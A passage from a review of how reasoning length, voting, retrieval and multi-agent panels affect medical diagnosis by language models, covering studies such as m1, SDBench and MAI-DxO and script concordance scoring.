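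### Where longer thinking stops paying

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *m1* that extra thinking stopped helping at about 4,000 tokens, beyond which accuracy could decline. Budget forcing, which prompts the model to keep thinking, did little for overall accuracy and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, because a model with a mistaken belief about medicine could reconsider a correct answer and reject it.

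Their results also show the relative size of the effect of thinking. They tested m1 alongside its base model, Qwen2.5, and several versions of HuatuoGPT-o1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks and the average over all ten question sets.

| Model | PubMedQA | MedQA | MedXpertQA | Average of ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary prompt | 71.3 | 61.5 | 12.2 | 51.3 |
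| Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step prompt | 72.6 | 64.5 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| m1-7B, 1,000 training examples | 77.5 | 71.0 | 16.3 | 57.8 |
| m1-7B, 23,000 training examples | 75.8 | 75.8 | 19.8 | 60.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 78.6 | 71.6 | 15.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary prompt | 68.0 | 75.3 | 13.9 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step-by-step prompt | 68.9 | 74.9 | 14.6 | 61.0 |
| m1-32B, 1,000 training examples | 77.6 | 83.5 | 25.5 | 68.2 |
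| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 79.9 | 88.9 | 23.5 | 71.1 |

Asking Qwen2.5 to think step by step raised its average score by 2.1 points at 7 billion parameters and by 0.3 points at 32 billion. Almost half of the 2.1-point gain came from one set of graduate-level science questions. Training on 1,000 worked examples then added about 4 points to the smaller model and 7 to the larger. After this training, the larger version of m1 scored about 10 points higher than the smaller one.

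Longer thinking can't explain all of m1's gains from training. Training raised the PubMedQA score by about 5 points for the smaller model and 9 for the larger, yet the Yonsei team found that a larger thinking budget made little difference there. Huang and colleagues drew their training examples from a pool that included PubMedQA questions, so m1 may have learned, for instance, when the expected answer is "maybe".

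A model without training in reasoning seems to do best with much shorter reasoning. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason in about 100 to 600 words, in steps of 100. Accuracy on four medical benchmarks peaked at roughly 200 to 300 words and then declined. That is perhaps 400 tokens, a tenth of the best length for m1, although the smaller m1 is the same network with further training. The peak is approximate because it comes from a quadratic curve fitted to six lengths. Still, the tenfold difference suggests that no single length suits medical questions in general, and that training largely determines how much thinking a model can use.

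One study, which aimed mainly to save computation, tested a method called selective chain of thought. The prompt tells the model to decide whether a question needs reasoning, and to answer directly if it doesn't. The study compared this with always reasoning, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four benchmarks each. Selective reasoning lowered accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, by between 0.4 and 2.9 percentage points. It raised accuracy by 0.2 points in one and by 5.7 in the other, though the larger gain amounts to 14 questions out of 244.

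Zhan and colleagues report that the selective method saved 8% to 47% of tokens and 13% to 45% of running time. In their detailed results, however, Llama used slightly more tokens with that method on two benchmarks and only 3% fewer on a third. On PubMedQA it wrote 7% more tokens but finished 13% sooner, so something other than shorter reasoning must have saved time. The main comparison also lacks a condition in which the models always answer directly, so the study can't show whether the models chose the right questions to reason about or whether reasoning was seldom needed.

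### One long trace, repeated revision or a vote

The Yonsei team also compared sequential with parallel scaling, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1. In sequential scaling, the model repeatedly wrote up to 512 tokens, received the word "wait" and revised its response. In parallel scaling, it produced several separate responses, and the team chose among them using the shortest-majority vote described earlier. The team also tried combinations of the two, and compared all of these approaches with a single trace of up to 8,192 tokens.

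On PubMedQA, repeated revision lowered the accuracy of both models, and voting did better than a longer trace. On MedQA and MedBullets, m1 did best with the budget split equally between revision and voting, but one long trace did about as well. HuatuoGPT-o1 gained little from revision or a larger budget on either set. On the text version of MedXpertQA, m1 did best with revision alone, slightly ahead of one long trace, while HuatuoGPT-o1 scored about the same with every method. On MedCalc-Bench, revision helped both models, but a single long trace helped more. Calculations depend on carrying exact intermediate values forward, so breaking the work into 512-token pieces may reduce accuracy.

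The team also measured coverage, the share of questions for which at least one response gave the right answer. As m1 revised its answers on PubMedQA, coverage rose while accuracy fell. The team interprets this to mean that m1 found right answers and then abandoned them. That probably happened in some cases, but PubMedQA has only three possible answers, so a model that keeps changing its answer will soon reach the right one by chance. Rising coverage is therefore weak evidence that revision helped m1 work out the right answer.

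Based on these results, the team recommended voting for easy questions, revision for difficult ones and a larger budget for calculations. Voting was also faster. But the recommendations are based on only two small models, and they are hard to apply in a hospital, where nobody knows in advance how difficult a patient's case will be.

Byun, Park and colleagues (2025) tested another form of parallel scaling on images in *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*. A small model, Llama 3.2-Vision, described an image without being asked about any disease, then used that description to choose a diagnosis. The researchers repeated this 16 times per image and used the share of positive diagnoses as the probability of disease. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher probability than a randomly chosen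 healthy one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

For bowel cancer in tissue samples, the AUC was 0.557 when the model gave one direct answer and 0.475 when it reasoned step by step in a single stage. With the two-stage method, it rose from 0.544 with one description to 0.653 with 16. For eye disease caused by diabetes, the two-stage method rose from 0.570 to 0.705, but 16 direct answers did just as well (0.707). Some of these gains arise because the AUC measures how well the model ranks images. One yes-or-no answer can only sort images into two groups, whereas 16 answers can rank them much more finely, even if the typical answer is no more accurate.

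### What thinking can't supply

Huang and colleagues examined m1's failures and concluded that missing medical knowledge was often the bottleneck. A longer chain of thought can combine facts that the model has learned. In the earlier example of the mechanic, it can connect the small pupils and wheezing with pesticide, and pesticide with atropine. But if the model never learned that atropine blocks the pesticide's effect, more reasoning can only produce a guess at the treatment.

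Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from general principles. Any method that only runs a fixed model for longer is then a way of processing what the model already contains, and processing can't create new information about the answer. If there are m equally likely answers, and the trained model contains I bits of information about which one is right, a standard result called Fano's inequality limits how well any such method can do:

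error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

Suppose only one of 1,000 drugs is an antidote to a rare poison, and nothing in the model's training data identifies it. The model then has no information about the answer, so I is 0. Since log₂ 1,000 is about 10, the error rate is at least 90%. Random guessing would do even worse than this bound, with an error rate of 99.9%. If the model has learned enough to narrow the options to about 125 drugs, I is 3 bits and the error rate is still at least 60%. The same limit applies to long reasoning traces, revision and voting.

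Few medical facts are as arbitrary as a birthday. Someone who knows how a poison acts can often infer what kind of drug would counteract it, so reasoning can sometimes make up for a gap in memory. The link between a rare disease and a particular gene is more arbitrary, and so closer to what the theorem assumes. Most diagnostic questions probably fall between these extremes, though the theorem doesn't determine where.

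To see how much the limit matters in practice, Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of general knowledge questions, without internet access. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. FACTS Parametric contains questions of wider interest. FRAMES questions often require several facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album released the year Picasso died. The researchers instructed most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

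Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. On FRAMES, GPT-5 improved by a few points between low and medium effort but no further at high effort, even though its reasoning traces more than doubled in length.

More thinking also led several models to give more wrong answers, which Zhao and colleagues count as hallucinations. Between low and high effort, the share of SimpleQA questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more thinking, but 93% of the errors it avoided became "I don't know" rather than correct answers. Extra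 thinking mainly changed how willing the models were to answer. This change doesn't show up in the score of an exam that gives no credit for "I don't know", although for a doctor a confident wrong answer is much worse than admitting ignorance.

The reasoning traces suggest one way this happens. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They add that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and only 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably came after more tokens at high effort. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence for their explanation than the example is.

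### The first few hundred tokens

Even on questions of fact, some thinking was often better than none. Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with thinking on and off, or with the nearest available setting. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA with about 480 tokens of thinking, and from 14.6% to 64.9% on FRAMES with about 675. Without thinking, GPT-5 often declined to answer, so part of the gain came from answering more questions. But the share of its attempted answers that were correct also rose, from 45% to 74% on SimpleQA and from 58% to 81% on FRAMES.

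Other models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by less than 3 points on each set. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B went from 8.3% to 17.0% on FRAMES but did not improve on SimpleQA, where it answered fewer than 4% of the questions correctly with or without thinking. These results fit the idea that thinking helps a model find and combine what it has learned, and stops helping once the model is using all the relevant knowledge it has.

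An exam score that rises with the thinking budget does not prove that a model reached its answers by inference, because thinking can evidently help with recall too. GPT-5 recalled twice as many obscure facts after a few hundred tokens of thinking. This weakens an argument by the Yonsei team, who could not rule out that the models had seen benchmark questions during training, but argued that a model repeating memorised answers would not have improved with a larger budget.

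### Looking up the missing facts

If a model is limited by missing knowledge, longer thinking should help more when it can look things up. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions about hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

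Reasoning can also help a model decide what to look up. *RAR²* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about an infant with weakness in the arms and upper body. The useful reference pages are about infant botulism, but the question doesn't contain that term, so a search based on its wording is likely to miss them. In the paper's method, the model first reasons about which medical knowledge the question might involve, and a keyword search then uses that reasoning to find passages in a collection of 30 million medical documents.

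Qwen2.5-7B received 32 passages from each search. Searching with the question alone left its accuracy unchanged or lowered it on most benchmarks, while searching with the model's reasoning did 4.8% better on average. Without further training, the full method raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 47.2% to 54.3%. Training the model to reason before and after the search raised the average to 60.5%.

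This supports the account of the knowledge limit, but it also shows that reference material alone isn't enough. The model must already know enough to suspect botulism, or at least to write something that leads the search to it. On MedXpertQA, the most difficult benchmark, the fully trained system answered only 21.0% of questions correctly.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about small differences between medical scores. Xu and colleagues measured 64.3% on MedQA for m1-7B. They say they used the version trained on 23,000 examples, for which its developers reported 75.8%. The 11.5-point gap is larger than most of the gains that researchers attribute to thinking, and differences in prompts, length limits or question format might explain it.

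### Step-by-step prompts on clinical records

Unlike exam questions, which are short and well written, hospital notes are long, repetitive and full of abbreviations. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text in nine languages, including notes, case reports and online consultations. One prompt asked for the answer with no explanation, and the other asked the model to work step by step before answering. With the step-by-step prompt, 82 of the 95 models scored lower.

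The losses were mostly modest for the best models. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 44.8 to 43.3, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1 and GPT-4o from 44.2 to 40.7. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, which did very well on exam questions, fell from 41.0 to 38.1. The largest drop was 9.6 points, for the small medical model BioMistral-7B. Thirteen models did not score lower, but only three of them gained more than a point. The researchers also tried four other pairs of prompts on four of the models, and all four models again scored lower, by an average of between 2.0 and 3.1 points.

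The scores cover much more than diagnosis. In many of the tasks, the model extracts names or events from a note, or assigns a standard code to a condition. A model that only has to copy a drug name from a note has little to work out, and a long discussion gives it more chances to make a mistake. For question answering and summaries, Wu and colleagues used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases the response shares with a reference text, so a model that gives the same medical advice in different words scores lower. The headline score averages all 87 tasks, so it doesn't measure how much step-by-step prompting affected diagnosis.

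Some models may also have reasoned without the step-by-step prompt. A model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning trace by default, and telling it not to explain its answer doesn't necessarily prevent this. For DeepSeek-R1, the experiment may have compared a reasoning trace alone with a reasoning trace plus a written explanation.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models let us separate the two, because Wu and colleagues tested several sizes with thinking on and off, using both direct and step-by-step prompts. The table gives the overall scores. Those for direct prompts with thinking off are calculated from the step-by-step score and the reported change.

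| Qwen3 size | Thinking off, direct prompt | Thinking off, step-by-step prompt | Thinking on, direct prompt | Thinking on, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14 billion | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 30 billion | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| 32 billion | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Under the direct prompt, switching on the model's own thinking raised the score at every size, by between 1.7 and 6.1 points. Three smaller versions show the same pattern. The thinking that the developers had trained into the model therefore helped on the same tasks where step-by-step prompting did harm. This comparison covers one family of models, but it means the study is good evidence against asking for a written explanation in the answer and much weaker evidence against test-time reasoning.

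When thinking was already on, the step-by-step prompt still lowered scores by 1.5 to 6.5 points. Models reasoned in both conditions, so too little or too much reasoning can't easily explain the drop. One possible cause is that models more often failed to put the final answer in the required format after a long explanation. Wu and colleagues limited a later analysis to models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time under the step-by-step prompt, which implies that some models did not.

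### Do long traces cause the errors?

Wu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered scores more when the written reasoning was longer. For four models, they sorted the responses to each task into ten groups by length, then compared the step-by-step and direct scores on the same questions. GPT-4o's loss grew from about 5% in the groups with the shortest responses to about 15% in those with the longest. For Me-LLaMA, a medical model, the loss grew from about 5% to 22%. Because the questions were the same in each comparison, the pattern can't arise merely because harder questions get longer responses and lower scores.

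As with the mathematics problems, finding more errors in longer traces doesn't show that length caused them, because a model may write more after its reasoning has gone wrong. Suppose a model sometimes misreads a date and then needs several extra sentences to reconcile it with the rest of the record. The longest traces will contain most of the errors, but shortening them would not correct the date. Experiments that set the length in advance, as Zhan and colleagues did, avoid this problem.

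Step-by-step prompting harmed performance less when the reasoning trace mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's record. Traces that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations for tests. These findings suggest that models make errors when they fail to use information in the record or mishandle its figures, but they are correlations, and a note full of laboratory values may simply be harder to interpret.

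The researchers used OpenAI's o3 to classify errors in the traces of four models on two diagnosis tasks and one task of predicting whether a patient would die. They had o3 check for claims unsupported by the record or by medical knowledge, omissions of important facts, and incomplete reasoning.

| Error in the trace | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | Me-LLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or false claim | 7.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 27.5% |
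| Omission | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 87.8% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 96.8% |

The three general models mostly erred by adding something false, such as by treating a past condition as current. Me-LLaMA's figures are so high that it can hardly have produced usable reasoning. A clinical expert reviewed 200 of the judgements and agreed with at least 97% of the errors o3 flagged. This makes the flagged errors credible, but it doesn't measure how many errors o3 missed. The false claims also may not have caused the lower scores, since a trace can contain a false statement and still end in the right diagnosis.

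### Newer models and effort settings

Step-by-step prompting hurt some models much more than others, and newer models didn't always lose less. On the clinical records, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3.3 points and the later Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. An updated version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 0.4 points with thinking on and gained 0.6 with it off. But gpt-oss-120b, also from 2025, lost 5.1 points. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones.

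Effort settings give users a more natural control than a prompt, because the developers trained the model to respond to them. GPT-5's results on general knowledge suggest that going from no thinking to a little matters far more than going from medium effort to high. GPT-5.2 also did better on a British medical exam in Thinking mode than in Instant mode, but the comparison had only those two settings, and Instant was already right almost 95% of the time. Neither result shows how much effort a difficult diagnosis needs. To find out, researchers would need to test one current model at every effort setting, on open cases that it often gets wrong, with "I don't know" as an acceptable answer.

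## Can reasoning models work up a case step by step?

A model that reads a complete case sees the result of every useful test without having to order any. In sequential diagnosis, it has to request each result and bear the cost, which exposes mistakes that a complete case hides. The model may settle on a disease too early, order far too many scans, or never order the test that would have identified the disease. Brodeur and colleagues' emergency cases also unfolded over time, but the hospital's staff had already chosen the tests. *DxDirector*, a paper on a model designed to lead a diagnosis from a vague first complaint onward, argues that models have so far served only as tools for physicians.

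The best-known test of the whole process is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The paper also introduced a system for solving the benchmark's cases, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, with newer models, a second set of cases and physicians who could consult reference works.

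### How a case unfolds

SDBench consists of 304 consecutive clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A model or physician starts with a case summary of two or three sentences, and on each turn can ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, supplies the answers. It is OpenAI's o4-mini and has access to the full published case, including the diagnosis. Physicians wrote rules that limit its answers to what a clinician could have learned from the same question or test. It refuses vague orders such as "blood work" and doesn't interpret results.

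Solvers often ask for information that the published article doesn't contain. At first the Gatekeeper replied that such results weren't available, but solvers could infer from this that they had departed from the original work-up, and it discouraged reasonable alternatives. Nori and colleagues therefore had the Gatekeeper invent a result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and agreed after discussion that none gave away the diagnosis.

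OpenAI's o3 grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or a 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the solver named the right disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. The solver can submit only one diagnosis, so it can't earn credit by listing the right disease among several. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 answers, half from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and half from human solvers. They disagreed with o3 on five, and in four of those they thought o3's grade was too strict.

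The benchmark also totals the cost of each workup. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions in a row, until the solver orders a test. A language model translates each test into standard American billing codes, which the benchmark prices using a 2023 list from one large health system. The total is a proxy for burdens that the benchmark doesn't track, such as pain, risk and delay. Because extra questions within a visit are free, a solver can save a lot of money by asking them before it orders tests.

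### A panel of five simulated doctors

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and steps that has an existing model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish those diseases. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and for tests that could refute it. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would add little, and Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. Because one model plays all five roles, Dr. Challenger can't raise a disease that the model never learned about.

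Nori and colleagues tested several versions of the panel. The basic version has no explicit limit on spending. The budgeted version is given an estimate of what its orders will cost and can cancel orders in response. In the ensemble version, several panels work on the case independently, and a final panel chooses among their diagnoses.

### One case from complaint to diagnosis

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on a case the day the journal published it, June 26, 2025, so the model can't have seen the published case in training. They print the transcript in their paper. The opening summary described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and major blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen.

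The system asked fifteen questions in three rounds. Answers in the first round showed that she had been thirsty and passing a lot of urine for two months, and had recently started taking desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine. In the third round the system asked why, and the answer was central diabetes insipidus, a shortage of the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. It also asked about recent scans, which had shown thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

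It ordered tests only after that. IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in many organs, was first on its list. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third. A cheap blood test could support the first candidate by showing a high level of the antibody IgG4, but the level was normal. The system moved IgG4-related disease to third place and Erdheim-Chester disease to first. It then ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidneys, a test of the sample for the BRAF V600E mutation, and X-rays of the leg bones. All the results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease.

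Last, the program asks the model whether it is sure and invites it to order more tests. The model repeated its diagnosis, which was correct.

The system worked in a sensible order, asking questions before requesting tests and requesting a blood test before a biopsy, and it gave up its leading diagnosis when the evidence went against it. But the labels in the transcript show that the Gatekeeper had invented much of the decisive evidence, including the desmopressin and the reason for it, the normal IgG4 level, the appearance of the biopsy under the microscope and the leg X-rays. The earlier scans and the mutation came from the published case.

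Nori and colleagues defend invented results as what the test would probably have shown. But real tests sometimes mislead. A biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue, and a patient can have a raised antibody level for some unrelated reason. The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and must invent results that fit the case, so its results may mislead less often than real ones. Every test would then be more informative than it is in a hospital, and solvers that order many tests would benefit most. The physicians who reviewed the Gatekeeper's answers looked for leaks and other improper replies, rather than checking whether invented results mislead as often as real ones.

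### Model, structure and repeated attempts

The preprint's results allow a rough division of the gains. The models attempted all 304 cases, and the physicians attempted the 56 newest.

| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
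| o3 as several panels (ensemble) | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3 raised accuracy by 29 percentage points. Turning o3 into a panel added another 3.3 points, or ten of the 304 cases. That gain was not statistically significant, but the fall in cost was. Running an ensemble of several panels added a further 3.6 points, or eleven cases, and the ensemble was significantly more accurate than o3 alone.

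Like the gap between o1 and GPT-4, the 29-point difference doesn't measure the effect of thinking alone. o3 also spent almost three times as much, so it had more evidence to reason about. Nori and colleagues suggest that better reasoning models recognise when a case is complicated, consider more diseases and order tests to match, while weaker models spend less because they never consider the right disease. If this plausible explanation is right, some of the benefit of reasoning comes from choosing what to find out. But they didn't compare the same model with thinking on and off. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* did, and found that thinking usually made stepwise diagnosis less accurate.

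The effect of structure is also hard to isolate, because the panel was compared with o3 using a very plain prompt. That prompt instructed the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but did not mention money. o3 spent $7,850 without being asked to economise, and one added sentence about cost might have closed part of the gap. The developers had also refined the panel while they had access to 248 of the cases, though it did about as well on the 56 that they kept hidden.

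The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across all the models tested, and weaker models gained most. The gains were significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini. One reason may be that the panel's debate is a chain of thought. The plain prompt included no instruction to reason, whereas the panel makes a model write down its candidate diseases and the case against them before each decision. A reasoning model does something like this unprompted. That can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model and presumably gained significantly. o3 also had fewer errors left to correct.

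The ensemble resembles majority voting, except that a final panel picks the answer. Nori and colleagues didn't give plain o3 several attempts at each case, so repeated attempts without the five roles might have worked as well. Besides repeating the reasoning, the ensemble gathers more evidence than a single panel does, because each panel orders its own tests.

One comparison does show the value of waiting for a result before deciding what to do next. The panel could normally ask up to five questions or order up to three tests at once. When Nori and colleagues limited it to one request at a time on the 56 newest cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9%, but its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. One test's result sometimes makes the next test unnecessary, so a solver that orders both at once pays for a test it didn't need.

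They also describe a case where the panel's approach made a clear difference. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 focused on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital in its first round. It asked about hand sanitizer, the simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total cost of $795. The researchers found this example by looking through cases where the two systems disagreed, so it does not show how often the panel helps.

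### Newer models and emergency cases

In the *Science* version, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 conference cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Most of that accuracy came from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives 78.9% for GPT-5 with a short prompt, at about $8,400 per case. Organising GPT-5 as a panel raised accuracy by about four points, or some 13 cases, and saved about $3,000 per case. Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gained far more, rising from 46.4% to almost 69%, but still did worse as a panel than GPT-5 did alone.

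Microsoft's researchers say strong models gain less from the panel because their accuracy is already closer to its ceiling, Inc. Russia reports. A company representative added that the panel is meant to improve both accuracy and cost. The ceiling explanation fits GPT-5 but not GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The panel raised GPT-5.5 from 72% to almost 87%, a larger gain than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.5 alone did worse than GPT-5 alone. GPT-5.5 alone doesn't seem to have ordered too few tests, since its bill was slightly higher than with the panel. The short prompt may suit some models badly, in which case part of the panel's apparent benefit comes from a poor baseline.

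The second set consisted of 325 patients admitted to a hospital from its emergency department. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly, compared with 46.8% for physicians. The panel did not clearly improve accuracy or cost, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, so the lead over physicians on these cases came almost entirely from the model. The panel's five roles may matter mainly for rare diseases, where the obvious first guess is often wrong.

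### Who were the physicians?

For the preprint, Microsoft recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. The most accurate physician was right 41% of the time, less often than GPT-4o.

In practice, a generalist who saw one of these patients would usually refer them to a specialist or discuss the case with colleagues, but the study allowed neither. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases cover so many fields, and they argue that nobody could expect a single doctor to master them all. They ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team, but they tested it only against individual physicians.

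They also barred the physicians from using search engines, since the published cases are online. The physicians in the *Science* version could consult reference materials and got 36.1% of the conference cases right. The comparison with the earlier 19.9% is loose, because the group of physicians may have changed too, but it suggests that working from memory had lowered their accuracy. MAI-DxO was a little over twice as accurate as the physicians on these cases, down from about four times. The solvers worked only from text, as in Brodeur and colleagues' study.

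The cost comparison is less certain than the accuracy comparison. IBTimes UK reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a half and a third as much as the physicians'. If GPT-5 as a panel cost about $5,400 per case, the physicians must have spent at least $10,800, more than three times as much as in the preprint. Either access to references led physicians to order far more tests, or the two reports describe different versions of the system. Nori and colleagues call their prices first-order approximations and note that the same prices apply to every solver. The totals are therefore comparable, but the prices may still be wrong, and a different strategy would be best at a hospital where a long conversation costs more and a scan costs less.

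Because the cases are published, a model might also recognise one from its training data. The 56 hidden cases are a reasonable check on this for the preprint, since most of them were published after the models' training data ended. The check is weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out long after the newest case, although its score of 72% without the panel seems too low for a model that had memorised the answers.

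Another limit is that none of the conference patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so no solver had to conclude that nothing serious was wrong and stop testing. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. Microsoft plans to assess MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients who consent will use it alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

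### When the evidence arrives in fixed stages

Simpler studies release a case in stages but decide in advance what each stage contains, so the model doesn't choose its tests. Rao and colleagues' comparison of 21 models worked this way, which may help explain why the models did better on the final diagnosis than on the differential. With fixed stages, a poor early differential does little harm to the final diagnosis because the model receives the decisive result anyway. A model that has to choose its own tests is unlikely to order one for a disease it hasn't considered.

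Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, show how large this problem could be. They tested four Chinese models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Each model listed three possible diseases from the early information, then received further results and gave a final diagnosis. The table shows the number of correct answers for the 28 relapsing polychondritis cases.

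| Model | Right disease among the first three | Right disease ranked first | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Doubao's final diagnosis was right in 22 cases, but its early list had included the disease in only 12. In at least ten cases, therefore, it reached the right diagnosis only after it was given further test results. The same is true of DeepSeek-V3 in at least eight cases. If these models had had to order the tests themselves, they might not have ordered some of them. For the common lung disease, by contrast, every model already ranked the right diagnosis first in at least 23 of the 28 cases, and further results changed little.

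Wang and colleagues didn't compare models with and without reasoning, so their study can't show whether reasoning would have improved the early lists. They examined the 55 wrong final diagnoses of the rare disease and counted 61 errors. The most common error, which occurred 21 times, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal laboratory result that should have counted against the model's diagnosis.

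## Do models revise a diagnosis correctly when the evidence changes?

A model that ignores a normal laboratory result, as the Chinese models often did, has failed to revise its diagnosis. Complete cases seldom reveal this failure, so researchers change one thing about a case and observe how the answer changes. Some add a new finding, which should usually make a diagnosis more or less likely. Others remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question, which changes nothing about the patient. Others insert a physician's mistaken opinion, which deserves some weight if the physician is usually right.

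### Scoring a single revision

In script concordance tests, which come from medical education, the solver rates how a new finding changes a hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). No single rating is correct. The usual scoring rule gives partial credit for ratings that only some of the expert panel chose:

credit = experts who chose that rating / experts who chose the most popular rating

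Take the woman who became breathless a week after her knee operation. The hypothesis is a clot in the lungs, and the new finding is a normal chest X-ray. Clots seldom show up on an X-ray, but pneumonia and heart failure often do, so a normal result makes a clot somewhat more likely. Suppose ten emergency physicians vote like this:

| Rating | Votes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
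| 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| +1 | 5 | 1 |
| +2 | 2 | 0.4 |

A solver who answers +2 gets the direction right but scores lower than one who thinks the X-ray changes nothing. A physician whose ratings vary as the panel's do would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76. So 76% is expert performance on items like this one, whereas on a multiple-choice exam it means that about one answer in four is wrong. A model's score on a script concordance test is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of people who took the same test.

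### Reasoning models and extreme ratings

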